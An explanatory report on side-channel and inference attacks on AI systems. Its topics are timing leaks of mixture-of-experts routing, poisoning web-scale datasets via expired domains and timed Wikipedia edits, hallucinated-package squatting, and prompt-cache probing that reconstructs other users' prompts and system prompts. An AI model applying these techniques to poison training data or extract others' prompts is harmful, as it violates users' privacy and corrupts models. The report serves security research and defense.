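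*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) measured timing differences in the matrix-multiplication unit of recent Intel server processors, which powers down in stages when idle. An operation takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has been idle for long enough. A program on the same core can time its own operation to learn whether the model has used the unit recently.

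The researchers tested this on a small model with two experts of unequal depth, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22. When the experts differed by at least eight layers, the attacker always identified the one in use. With a difference of four layers, the attacker had a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With a difference of two, the false-alarm rate was slightly higher than the hit rate. The experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite are all the same size, so these results are weak evidence about models of that kind. The attack revealed only which expert ran, and the researchers didn't try to recover any text from it.

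The same channel can show whether a model used its later layers. Some models stop early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. An attacker who already has a text can therefore use the timing to judge whether the model was trained on it. Kalyanapu and colleagues tested this on a 24-layer model they built that could stop after layer 12. They correctly flagged 78% of the training inputs and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for an advantage of 0.62.

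### How much text the selections contain

In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) assumed that the attacker already knows exactly which experts handled each token in every layer, and asked how much of the text that reveals. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers that picks four of 32 experts per layer.

There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's selection can carry at most about 15 bits, and 24 layers at most 363. The router chooses some combinations more often than others, so the measured entropies of the layers add up to only 206 bits. The true total is lower still because the layers' selections carry some of the same information. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes less than 18 bits. The selections could therefore hold enough information to identify the token, but these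 figures don't prove that they do, since much of the information may concern the token's context.

The researchers recorded the selections for 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 32 tokens. They trained one decoder to identify each token from its own selections and another to use the selections from the whole passage. On 10 million tokens of new text, the first decoder identified 63.1% of tokens correctly and the second 91.2%. The second could use neighboring tokens to settle doubtful cases, but only if the attacker has the selections in order.

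Ding and colleagues had reached similar percentages with a simpler decoder, but on narrower material. In one case, they trained it on replies to financial questions and tested it on other such replies. The 2026 result covers more varied text, so it is better evidence of how much information the selections contain. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do, because the selections were complete and free of errors. Nuriyev and Kulp also ran the model in the mode it uses to read prompts, where the side channels in *MoEcho* yielded only totals. Neither study recovered a prompt's text from an ordered record obtained by measurement.

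Some observers might not need a side channel. If several organizations share the work of running a model, a host that runs some of the layers can see which experts are selected in those layers. If the experts are spread over several machines, someone who can see when each machine is busy could identify the experts in use directly if each has its own machine, or through frequency analysis if they share machines. Nuriyev and Kulp describe both possibilities but tested neither. They replaced some of the selections with random ones to imitate measurement errors, which reduced accuracy but didn't eliminate it. They didn't measure accuracy with some layers missing or with a decoder trained on a different model, and they didn't systematically test longer passages.

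### What it costs to hide the lookups

The simplest way to hide a lookup is to read the whole table every time and keep only the needed row. An observer then sees the same activity whichever category is looked up, but the work grows with the size of the table.

Oblivious memory (ORAM) is quicker for large tables because it moves the data. Path ORAM, a common design, stores the rows in a tree and assigns each row a random path from the root to a leaf. To fetch a row, the program reads its entire path, takes out the row, assigns it a new random path, and writes the old path back with fresh encryption. If the same brand comes up ten times, an observer sees ten random paths. Circuit ORAM is a variant that does less work when it puts rows back.

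Umar and colleagues suggested computing embeddings instead of looking them up in a table. They adapted a technique that computes the embedding from the category number each time, using a fixed set of formulas and a small neural network. The technique performs the same operations and accesses the same memory for every category. They compared the methods on a recommendation model trained on advertising data and on GPT-2 medium, an older language model, which was given a 256-token prompt.

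| Method | Recommendation model: time | Recommendation model: memory | GPT-2 medium: time to first token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 2.0 ms | 12.0 GB | 184 ms |
| Reading the whole table | 45.0 s | 12.0 GB | 535 ms |
| Path ORAM | 762 ms | 40.4 GB | 3,356 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 39.9 ms | 40.4 GB | 251 ms |
| Computed embeddings | 20.0 ms | 0.04 GB | 190 ms |
| Computed for large tables, full reading for small ones | 17.5 ms | 0.04 GB | not applicable |

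For the recommendation model, even the fastest protection takes 17.5 milliseconds, nearly nine times as long as an ordinary lookup. That is still acceptable for many services, and accuracy didn't suffer. For GPT-2, protection adds only about 3% to the time, because the lookup is a small part of the model's work. Its predictions became slightly worse, and perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0.

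These methods hide which row the model uses, but not that somebody is using the model. Umar and colleagues explicitly leave request frequency, the number of lookups and prompt length visible.

The number of memory accesses alone can reveal information about users, as *FEDORA* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper considers a recommendation model that learns on users' own devices, each of which downloads only the rows it needs. The server can save time by fetching each requested row once, however many users want it. But if requests from a hundred users lead to a single fetch, an observer knows that all of them have the same value, even though ORAM hides what that value is.

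Their system randomizes the number of fetches. If users need *u* different rows, the basic version makes *k* fetches with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*ε*|*k*−*u*|/2</sup>. Changing one user's value changes *u* by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any given *k* by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. With *ε* = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so the number of fetches is only weak evidence about any one user. When *k* is larger than *u*, the server makes unnecessary fetches, and when *k* is smaller, some rows are missing from that round of training.

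Liu and colleagues estimated the time added to rounds of training that would otherwise take two minutes, with the table on a solid-state drive. At 100,000 requests per round, a conventional ORAM added 39% to 75%. Their design added 32% to 42% when it hid the number of distinct rows completely, and an average of 10% to 15% with *ε* = 1. At a million requests, their design made a round take roughly twice as long or longer, even with *ε* = 1.

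Mixture-of-experts models need further protection. A computed embedding would hide the token lookup, but the router would still send different tokens to different experts. One option is to run every expert and discard the unwanted results, but Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that this would take up to eight times as long in a model that normally uses two experts out of 16. It also wouldn't close the timing channel they describe, because the first multiplication after an idle period would still be slow and could reveal which expert the model needed. For that channel, they prefer powering down the matrix unit whenever the processor switches between programs, which uses 2% to 12% more power. Ding and colleagues propose restricting access to performance counters and running experts in random order, but they didn't test either measure. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators not log or export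 expert selections unless they protect them as carefully as the text, a precaution that requires no new hardware.

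## When and how often datasets and models are downloaded, from 2023

An observer usually needs a program on the same machine as a model, or some control over that machine, to see which rows or experts the model uses. Whoever runs the server that supplies a file can see downloads remotely. For many large AI datasets, those servers belong to people who have no connection to the dataset.

### Why one download reaches millions of websites

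LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, is a list of about five billion web addresses with a caption for each. The pictures themselves would take up several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems. Carlini (2023) wrote in the slides for a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that "you don't" distribute a dataset of five billion images.

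Anyone who wants the pictures runs a program that fetches each one on the list from the site that hosts it. Each site's operator can see the requests for that site's pictures. The addresses in LAION-400M, a smaller collection, are spread over about 5.6 million domains (names such as example.com), so a complete download sends requests to millions of sites.

Links in such lists stop working as sites close. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, another image dataset that consists of labels and addresses. So many links were dead that the download program had to keep drawing addresses until it had 100,000 intact pictures. Some dead links point to expired domains, which anyone can register to receive the requests meant for the old site.

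### Counting downloads from expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues used expired domains to measure how often people still download ten such datasets. For each dataset, they bought six domains, the three that had hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. From August 2022, their server answered every request for a picture with "not found" and recorded the time, the address requested, the headers and a scrambled form of the visitor's IP address. It received about 15 million requests a month.

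Search engines and other crawlers also visit old addresses, so the researchers needed a way to recognize a dataset download. They counted one when a single IP address met two conditions within some period: it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their six domains, including at least one from each, and at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures in that dataset. The first condition excludes visitors who look at a few pages, and the second excludes crawlers that fetch everything. The table shows the effect on a month of requests for CC-3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned pictures.

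| Condition applied | IP addresses | Picture requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| At least half of requests are for the dataset | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| At least 90% of the dataset's pictures requested | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

Fewer than 3% of the visitors made more than half of the requests. The published estimate for CC-3M is even more conservative, at least 29 downloads a month.

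The order of the requests is further evidence, because the datasets list their addresses in random order and most of the downloaders followed that order. A visitor who requested ten of the pictures in random order would match the list's order only once in about 3.6 million tries (10 factorial). Also, 77% of the traffic carried a browser description built into img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists.

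The auxiliary knowledge is the dataset's list of addresses, which anyone can get. The observer can use it to tell which dataset a visitor is downloading, and how fast, from log entries that would otherwise look like requests for thousands of unrelated old pictures. Some visitors finished downloading the pictures in Conceptual 12M, a list of 12 million, in a few hours, and others took weeks.

The estimates are probably low, because a download doesn't meet the conditions if it is spread over several IP addresses or covers only a subset. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. People who download it request only LAION pictures, but far fewer than 90% of them.

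### What the log is worth to an attacker

Someone who buys an expired domain can put any picture at the old address but can't change the caption in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets. To test the effect, they replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Replacing 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture as they intended in 60% of cases.

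An attacker's log would record when someone downloaded the altered pictures and from which IP address. It wouldn't show whether that person later trained a model, and the address might belong to a rented cloud server, which would reveal little about the customer. An attacker who keeps the domain doesn't need to know the download time in advance, since every later download will include the altered pictures. The download count is more useful for choosing which dataset to target, as the following minimum estimates show.

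| Dataset | Released | Addresses (millions) | Share for sale at $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 0.61% | 7 |

For the same money, an attacker could control a much larger share of FaceScrub than of CC-3M but would reach about a quarter as many downloads. Carlini and colleagues concluded that newer datasets attract more downloads, although CC-3M is an exception in this table. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures, only one had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was a domain speculator who served an advertisement in place of every picture.

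The main defense Carlini and colleagues proposed is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. By 2024, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, had added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues had added an option to img2dataset to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

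Rejecting pictures whose hashes don't match the originals discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Checking hashes also doesn't prevent monitoring, because the downloader has to request a picture before checking it, and the site has already logged the request by then.

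Publishing the pictures themselves from one place would remove the strangers from the process, but whoever runs the central server, or a mirror (a copy elsewhere), would see the complete download. This is an improvement for most users, who have to trust the maintainer anyway, but it does little for a company that wants to hide its interest in a dataset from the maintainer.

### When Wikipedia makes its snapshots

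Timing matters more to an attacker who can alter the data for only a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism quickly. AI developers generally train on snapshots of Wikipedia, not the live pages. If a bad edit is present when the snapshot program reads the page, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshots in 2022, the program that made them started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day to read the English edition. It read the articles in a fixed order and at a similar pace each time, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the program's progress. Wikimedia did not publish when the program read each article, but the researchers could estimate this by checking which edits in the public edit history appeared in an old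 snapshot. They could then predict roughly when the program would reach each article next.

Most of the predictions were within about 30 minutes of the estimated times, which were uncertain by up to another 27 minutes on average. About 32% of corrections took more than an hour, so a well-timed bad edit would often survive until the snapshot. An attacker could get altered text into an estimated 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

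These figures leave out the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from making so many edits. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they picked the best timing with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a patient attacker targeting a few articles could try several times.

They suggested two remedies. The first is for the program to read the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for that whole period to be sure of success. Since vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, they calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit. The second is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise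 the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The second remedy seems better because it works even if the attacker knows exactly when the program reads each article.

Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, though for other reasons. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month snapshot and began publishing files from a new system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its public task tracker. The new system writes files from an internal table of Wikipedia's content, which Wikimedia updates daily. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives the aim as a more dependable service.

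The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new files, because it depended on the order in which the old program did its work. However, the old system still produces one widely used set of article files, and the new exports start on the 1st of the month. An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, on a date that anyone can look up.

### Downloads of packages that chatbots invented

Developers install packages, or bundles of reusable code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Chatbots that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Whoever registers such a name can see how many people or programs try to install it.

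In December 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that chatbots kept recommending. To estimate how many downloads came from security scanners, which automatically download new packages, he also uploaded a package with a nonsense name that nobody would install on purpose. He reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that in three months the first package had more than 30,000 downloads he considered authentic.

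The nonsense package was a good control for downloads by scanners, but it couldn't show who made the other downloads or why. About 330 automated build systems, each reinstalling the hallucinated package once a day, would produce the same total. By February 2024, installation instructions from the Chinese company Alibaba also included the hallucinated name, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), so some downloads may have come from people who never asked a chatbot. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower total of more than 15,000 and also notes that the cause of the downloads is uncertain.

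*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a smaller test that relied on the timing of downloads. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen registered "react-codeshift", an npm package that had not existed until then, although 237 code repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run it. In his experience, an unused new package gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none after that. This one had about 74 on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He attributed the later downloads to AI agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but people can follow the same instructions, and twelve downloads is a small sample.

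Attackers rarely seem to register the package names that models invent. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 code samples from five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of these packages contained malware, and at least one was openly a placeholder to reserve the name. Researchers and defenders register names too, so a registration alone doesn't reveal its purpose.

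### What public download counters count

Sites that host models publish download counts, so an adversary can see how popular a model is without owning a domain or a package. Hugging Face, the leading site for open models, counts any request for certain files as a download, according to the October 2024 version of its *Models Download Stats*. The file is usually a settings file called config.json, and requests for its headers alone also count, though they transfer none of the model.

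For datasets, by contrast, Hugging Face counts all files that one IP address fetches within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Fifty colleagues who share an address can therefore count as one download, and one person can count several times if a slow connection draws out the download. Until September 2024 the site counted only datasets loaded through its own software library, so a jump around that date might reflect the new rule rather than new interest.

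*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and warned that bots, automated tests and repeated fetches inflate download counts, especially for small models. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as the models of six other organizations combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Counts can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers may add only one download.

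Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the totals. Lambert and Brand found that downloads correlated strongly with the other usage data they had. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models have in common, reached nearly the same results after leaving out the models with the most downloads. But leaving those out would not remove automated requests spread across thousands of ordinary models.

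Faked counts are a bigger problem for anyone interested in a single model. In May 2026 a repository imitating an OpenAI release reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained malware that stole passwords. The security company HiddenLayer considered the numbers almost certainly fake (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two simple patterns.

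The case shows that popularity can help an attacker in two ways. A well-known release is worth imitating because many people are looking for it, and a high download count makes the imitation look safe. HiddenLayer also found six malicious repositories on a related account, several of them named after popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This suggests that the attackers picked names people would search for, though there is no evidence that they consulted download counts.

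Less detailed counters would make some of these inferences harder. Eriksen's package had 86 downloads over six days, which is normal for a package that nobody uses. Only the daily figures made it look unusual. A model with millions of downloads would stand out even in a yearly total, so less detailed counters mainly protect assets with few users.

An observer with the right background knowledge can infer what someone downloaded even from a coarse count. Hugging Face shows an organization's administrators how many bytes each member has downloaded, but not which files. The sizes of public models are also public, so if a member's total rises by 61.3 gigabytes and only one popular model is that size, an administrator can make a good guess at what the member downloaded. Blackstone and colleagues' attack on encrypted search used document sizes in much the same way.

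### Decoy files

Defenders can use the same signal to detect intruders. A decoy is a file that no legitimate user has a reason to open, such as a fake dataset with a tempting name in a company's private storage. Its normal count is zero, so the defender doesn't have to work out a baseline, as Childs's analysts had to in 1918.

In practice the false alarm rate is only close to zero, and the difference matters. Suppose an intruder is present in one month out of 1,000 and downloads the decoy half the time. If employees or backup programs open it by accident in one month out of 100, only about 5% of alarms are due to an intruder. If accidents happen in one month out of 10,000, about 83% are. The second decoy is much better because it has a lower rate of false alarms, even though the advantage is almost the same in both cases, at 0.49 and 0.50.

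A public registry is a poor place for a decoy because scanners download everything new. Private storage is better if the defender keeps backups and security scans from setting off the alarm. An intruder who recognizes the decoy can leave it alone, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody got in.

Download counts can also help after a leak. Churilov accidentally left a list of invented package names public from April to November 2026. The archive had recorded 20 downloads, and there was one public copy. He compared the leaked names with similar unpublished ones and found no sign that the leak had increased registrations, although his sample was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

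## Shared prompt caches and the question of who else has used a text, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, researchers showed that on several AI services, one customer could check whether another had recently sent a given text. A customer only had to send the same text and time the reply.

### How a prompt cache works

Before a language model writes the first token of a reply, it must process the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which it uses again for every later token. In the models behind most chatbots, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore produce the same keys and values up to the first token that differs.

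A prompt cache stores these results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them when a later prompt has the same opening. This reuse is called a cache hit, and it makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. The match has to start at the beginning of the prompt. "Summarize this lease for the tenant" and "Summarize this lease for the landlord" share everything except the last word, but adding "Please" to the front of one of them would leave nothing to reuse.

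*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured response times on a model with 7 billion parameters. When prompts shared an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the response took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. Short matches save much less time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that one more matching token saves about 0.45 milliseconds on a model ten times as large.

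When tenants share a prompt cache, response speed can reveal what other tenants have sent. If an attacker sends a long text for the first time and the service answers as fast as it would answer a cached one, another tenant must have sent a text with the same opening recently enough for it to still be in the cache.

Some applications also have a semantic cache, which stores answers and returns one when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. A hit takes milliseconds instead of seconds, and it reveals what the earlier question was about but not its exact words.

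### An audit of 17 providers

Providers didn't always disclose whether they cached prompts or who shared the cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024.

The test compared two sets of response times. For the first set, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each a separate token, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. For the other set, an account sent 5,000 new random letters, which could not match anything in the cache. Under the null hypothesis, the first account's prompts do not affect the second account's response times, so both sets of times come from the same distribution.

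Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times for each set and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the cut-off time at which the share of faster responses differs most between the two sets. That difference is also the largest advantage an attacker could get by guessing "hit" whenever a response is faster than a cut-off. The researchers required a *p*-value below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and lower still when they ran several versions of a test. A provider without a shared cache would therefore test positive less than once in 100 million audits. With 250 response times in each set, a positive result requires an advantage of about 0.28.

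The researchers first tested whether a prompt ran faster when the same account sent it again. Where it did, they tested prompts with different endings, then two users in the same organization (a group of users who share a bill), then unconnected users. They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and at seven of those, unconnected users shared a cache.

| Provider | Model | Times the first account sent the prompt | Best advantage |
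|---|---|---:|---:|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.77 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.57 |
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 25 | 0.41 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.38 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.30 |

The advantages follow from the published *p*-values and slightly overstate the attacker's success, because the test picks the best cut-off after seeing the results. At Replicate, every response in the first set was faster than every response in the other. At Lepton, a single response was weak evidence. One reason may be that providers spread requests over many servers, each with its own cache. Gu and colleagues suspected this at OpenAI and Azure, where sending a prompt one or five times wasn't enough to detect caching.

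Detection was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens but fell toward chance as prompts got shorter, so the method worked better for contracts and long instructions than for one-line questions.

The eighth provider, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organization, as OpenAI did for its chat model GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented this, so the results also confirmed that the audit worked. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the audit can miss a cache. DeepSeek had a prompt cache and reported the number of cached tokens with each response, but Gu and colleagues couldn't detect the cache from response times.

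The researchers informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### A clue to a private model's design

The audit also revealed information about the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI had not published. This model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two main designs for such models are encoders, in which the intermediate results for each token depend on the whole text, and decoders, in which they depend only on that token and the ones before it.

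Gu and colleagues found that the prompt cache reused intermediate results even when the end of a prompt changed. The returned numbers changed with the ending, so the service wasn't just repeating a stored answer. If the model were an encoder, changing the ending would change all the intermediate results, and the cache would have nothing to reuse. The researchers therefore concluded that the model is a decoder, assuming that it is a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. An attacker could reach the same conclusion using only their own account, so separating customers' caches doesn't prevent this.

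A cache hit could show in the numbers a model returned as well as in the response time. In one series of 25 identical requests, six responses took less than 0.04 seconds and the others took at least 0.076. The fast responses also differed from the usual result by roughly 0.0001 or less per number. Gu and colleagues suspected that the cache stores its numbers less precisely. If so, delaying fast responses would not have hidden every hit on this model.

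### Confirming that somebody used a known text

A shared cache most easily reveals whether somebody has used a text that the attacker already has. In principle, the attacker needs only one request. The text can be public, because the attacker wants to learn whether others are interested in it. Song and colleagues give the example of an investment firm that has a model analyze a company's financial statements. A competitor who checks the cache for the same public documents might learn which companies the firm is considering.

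Song and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a document-summarizing application they built on DeepSeek's service. All its users went through one DeepSeek account and therefore shared a cache. The attacker had a list of 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and counted a response that began within two seconds as a hit. They report an accuracy of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If "accuracy" means the share of uploaded documents the attacker detected, as in their other experiments, the advantage is 0.84. Timing probably worked here, after failing in Gu and colleagues' test of DeepSeek, because the documents were long.

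A real attacker's list would contain mostly documents that nobody had uploaded. If only one in 1,000 had been used recently, fewer than 2% of the apparent hits would be real. Checking again wouldn't settle the doubtful cases, because the first check puts the document into the cache.

A cache hit also doesn't identify who submitted the text. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *InputSnatch* and consider it a serious practical limit on their attack. A hit on a standard contract or a popular public prompt could come from any of thousands of tenants. A hit reveals more if only one firm is likely to have the document.

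Sometimes the text itself contains a person's name. Song and colleagues set up a chatbot with a semantic cache and tried to detect requests about a particular person with a particular illness, such as Alice with heart disease. Using five differently worded questions, they detected 95% of these requests. They also wrongly flagged 15% of requests about Alice with a different illness and 6% of requests about somebody else with heart disease.

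Addagada describes a similar risk for exact matches. Suppose a bank's assistant puts every request into a fixed template that includes the account number. An attacker who knows the template can fill in account numbers from a list, one at a time, and check whether the bank has just handled a request about each account.

### Estimating how often a text is used

A cache hit shows that somebody used the text at least once during the storage period, but not how many times. To estimate the frequency, an attacker has to check repeatedly. Each check stores the text again, so the attacker has to wait for that entry to expire before checking again.

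Suppose the service deletes an entry once time *T* has passed since its last use, and other tenants use the text independently at an average rate *λ*. A check then produces a hit with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. If *T* is five minutes and 30% of checks are hits, *λT* is about 0.36, or 4.3 uses an hour. The attacker can make at most 288 checks a day. Even if they read every response correctly, a day's checks would only narrow the rate to between about 3.4 and 5.2 uses an hour.

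The estimate becomes unreliable for popular texts. At 60 uses an hour, more than 99% of checks are hits, and 600 uses an hour would look almost the same. Storing entries for longer makes a single use easier to detect but frequency harder to measure. If entries last a day, the attacker can check just once a day but can't tell one use from a thousand. Song and colleagues mention monitoring requests over time, but neither they nor Gu and colleagues tried to measure frequency.

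### Reconstructing a text the attacker has never seen

Recovering an unknown text takes many more requests, but a partly correct guess can also produce a hit, which reduces the number needed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible texts of 20 tokens. An attacker who can confirm each token before guessing the next needs at most 100,000 guesses per token, or two million in all. Most texts are also fairly predictable, so the attacker can use general knowledge of how people write as auxiliary knowledge, by first trying the tokens that a language model predicts are likely to come next.

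*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this principle in PromptPeek, an attack on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models to many users. When several requests are waiting, SGLang by default starts with those that have the longest match in the cache. It therefore answers a correct guess before the wrong ones, so the attacker can identify the correct guess from the order of the replies without measuring response times.

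The researchers ran a 13-billion-parameter model on a single GPU and used the same model to suggest guesses. The table shows how much it helped to know the template, which left only the user's own entries to guess.

| Type of prompt | Guesses per prompt, nothing known | Fully recovered | Guesses per prompt, template known | Entries fully recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Templates with blanks | 4,843 | 31% | 3,115 | 94% |
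| Role-playing instructions | 1,502 | 78% | 1,234 | 99% |
| Single instructions | 2,183 | 90% | 948 | 99.7% |

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate for attacks without prior knowledge, but this counts partly recovered prompts as successes. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses each, and a few rare tokens accounted for most of the guesses. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background information and 24 with some. In a fitness prompt with a known template, 60 guesses were enough to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. These counts exclude the many filler requests that the attack needs to make the change of order visible.

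PromptPeek also needed the victim's text to stay in memory while the attacker sent large numbers of requests. The attack recovered less text with more than 200 simulated users, although 200 users together sent less than one request a second. On a large public service, the attacker's requests would also have to reach the GPU that held the victim's text, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether they would.

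Song and colleagues also attacked SGLang, but used response times. The difference for one token is so small that a single measurement detected only 88% of matches, with false alarms in 10% of other cases. Ten measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%.

The targets were system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each user's message. This made the attack easier, because the attacker could put the instructions back into the cache at any time by using the chatbot, which isn't possible with another user's one-off prompt. The guesses came from a model trained on a collection of more than 350,000 artificial system prompts, and the 200 targets came from the same collection.

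On average, each recovered token took 5.6 guesses and 111 requests. The attack stopped working on a prompt after 80 failed guesses at the next token. It recovered an average of about 12 tokens from the 100 prompts where it did best, and 81 from the best one. Twelve tokens is often less than a sentence, though it can be enough to show what a chatbot is for.

Zheng and colleagues attacked vLLM, another open-source server, which matches text in blocks of 16 tokens. An attacker must guess a whole block to get a match, and Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10<sup>83</sup>. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the attacker knows the template. They simulated a medical consultation form with six fields and drew their guesses from about 16,000 records based on real conversations between patients and doctors.

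With limits on memory, time and request rate similar to those of a commercial service, the best method for finding the patient's illness succeeded in 62% of cases. The best method for recovering the whole form succeeded in 12.5% and took 1,086 attempts on average. Without those limits, another method recovered 49% of forms but needed more than 500,000 attempts on average. Under the limits, a simple baseline that guessed at random from what it had learned from the records still found the illness in 45.5% of cases and the whole form in 8%. Most of the success therefore came from having suitable records rather than from searching them cleverly.

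All three groups ran these reconstruction attacks on their own servers. Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts from live services, but failed because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token. Response times from OpenAI's embedding service ordinarily varied by tens of milliseconds, while a matching token might save only a fraction of a millisecond. One wrong token also ruins all later guesses, since they no longer begin like the victim's text. Cache entries also expire, so an attacker who needs 2,183 guesses within five minutes has to make more than seven a second, not counting fillers or repeated measurements.

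Gu and colleagues concluded that the simulated attacks were unlikely to threaten real services at the time. They thought known templates with blanks for personal information might be easier targets, which agrees with the results of PromptPeek and InputSnatch.

### Separate caches for each organization

Providers responded mainly by giving each organization its own cache. When OpenAI announced prompt caching for its chat models in October 2024, it stated that organizations don't share caches. *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024), an OpenAI guide from the same month, explains that only members of an organization can use its stored prompts. OpenAI therefore adopted the rule before Gu and colleagues published their audit, but it left a gap in its embedding service. Anthropic's current documentation, *Prompt caching*, also rules out sharing between organizations.

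Newer caches also reveal less about partial guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later models cache only prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic's newest models only those of at least 512. By default, the stored opening on these OpenAI models ends where a message ends. Anthropic likewise stores openings only up to particular points, which the customer can choose. A half-guessed message therefore produces no hit, and an attacker can't guess it token by token. Anyone who shares the cache can still check whether it holds a complete text they already know.

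Coworkers may still share a cache, and so may customers of an application whose developer sends all their requests through one account. Song and colleagues' document test exploited this arrangement. OpenAI's current documentation calls the problem "cache-hit probing" and recommends that developers use a separate cache key for each customer. The key is optional, so customers depend on the developer to set it.

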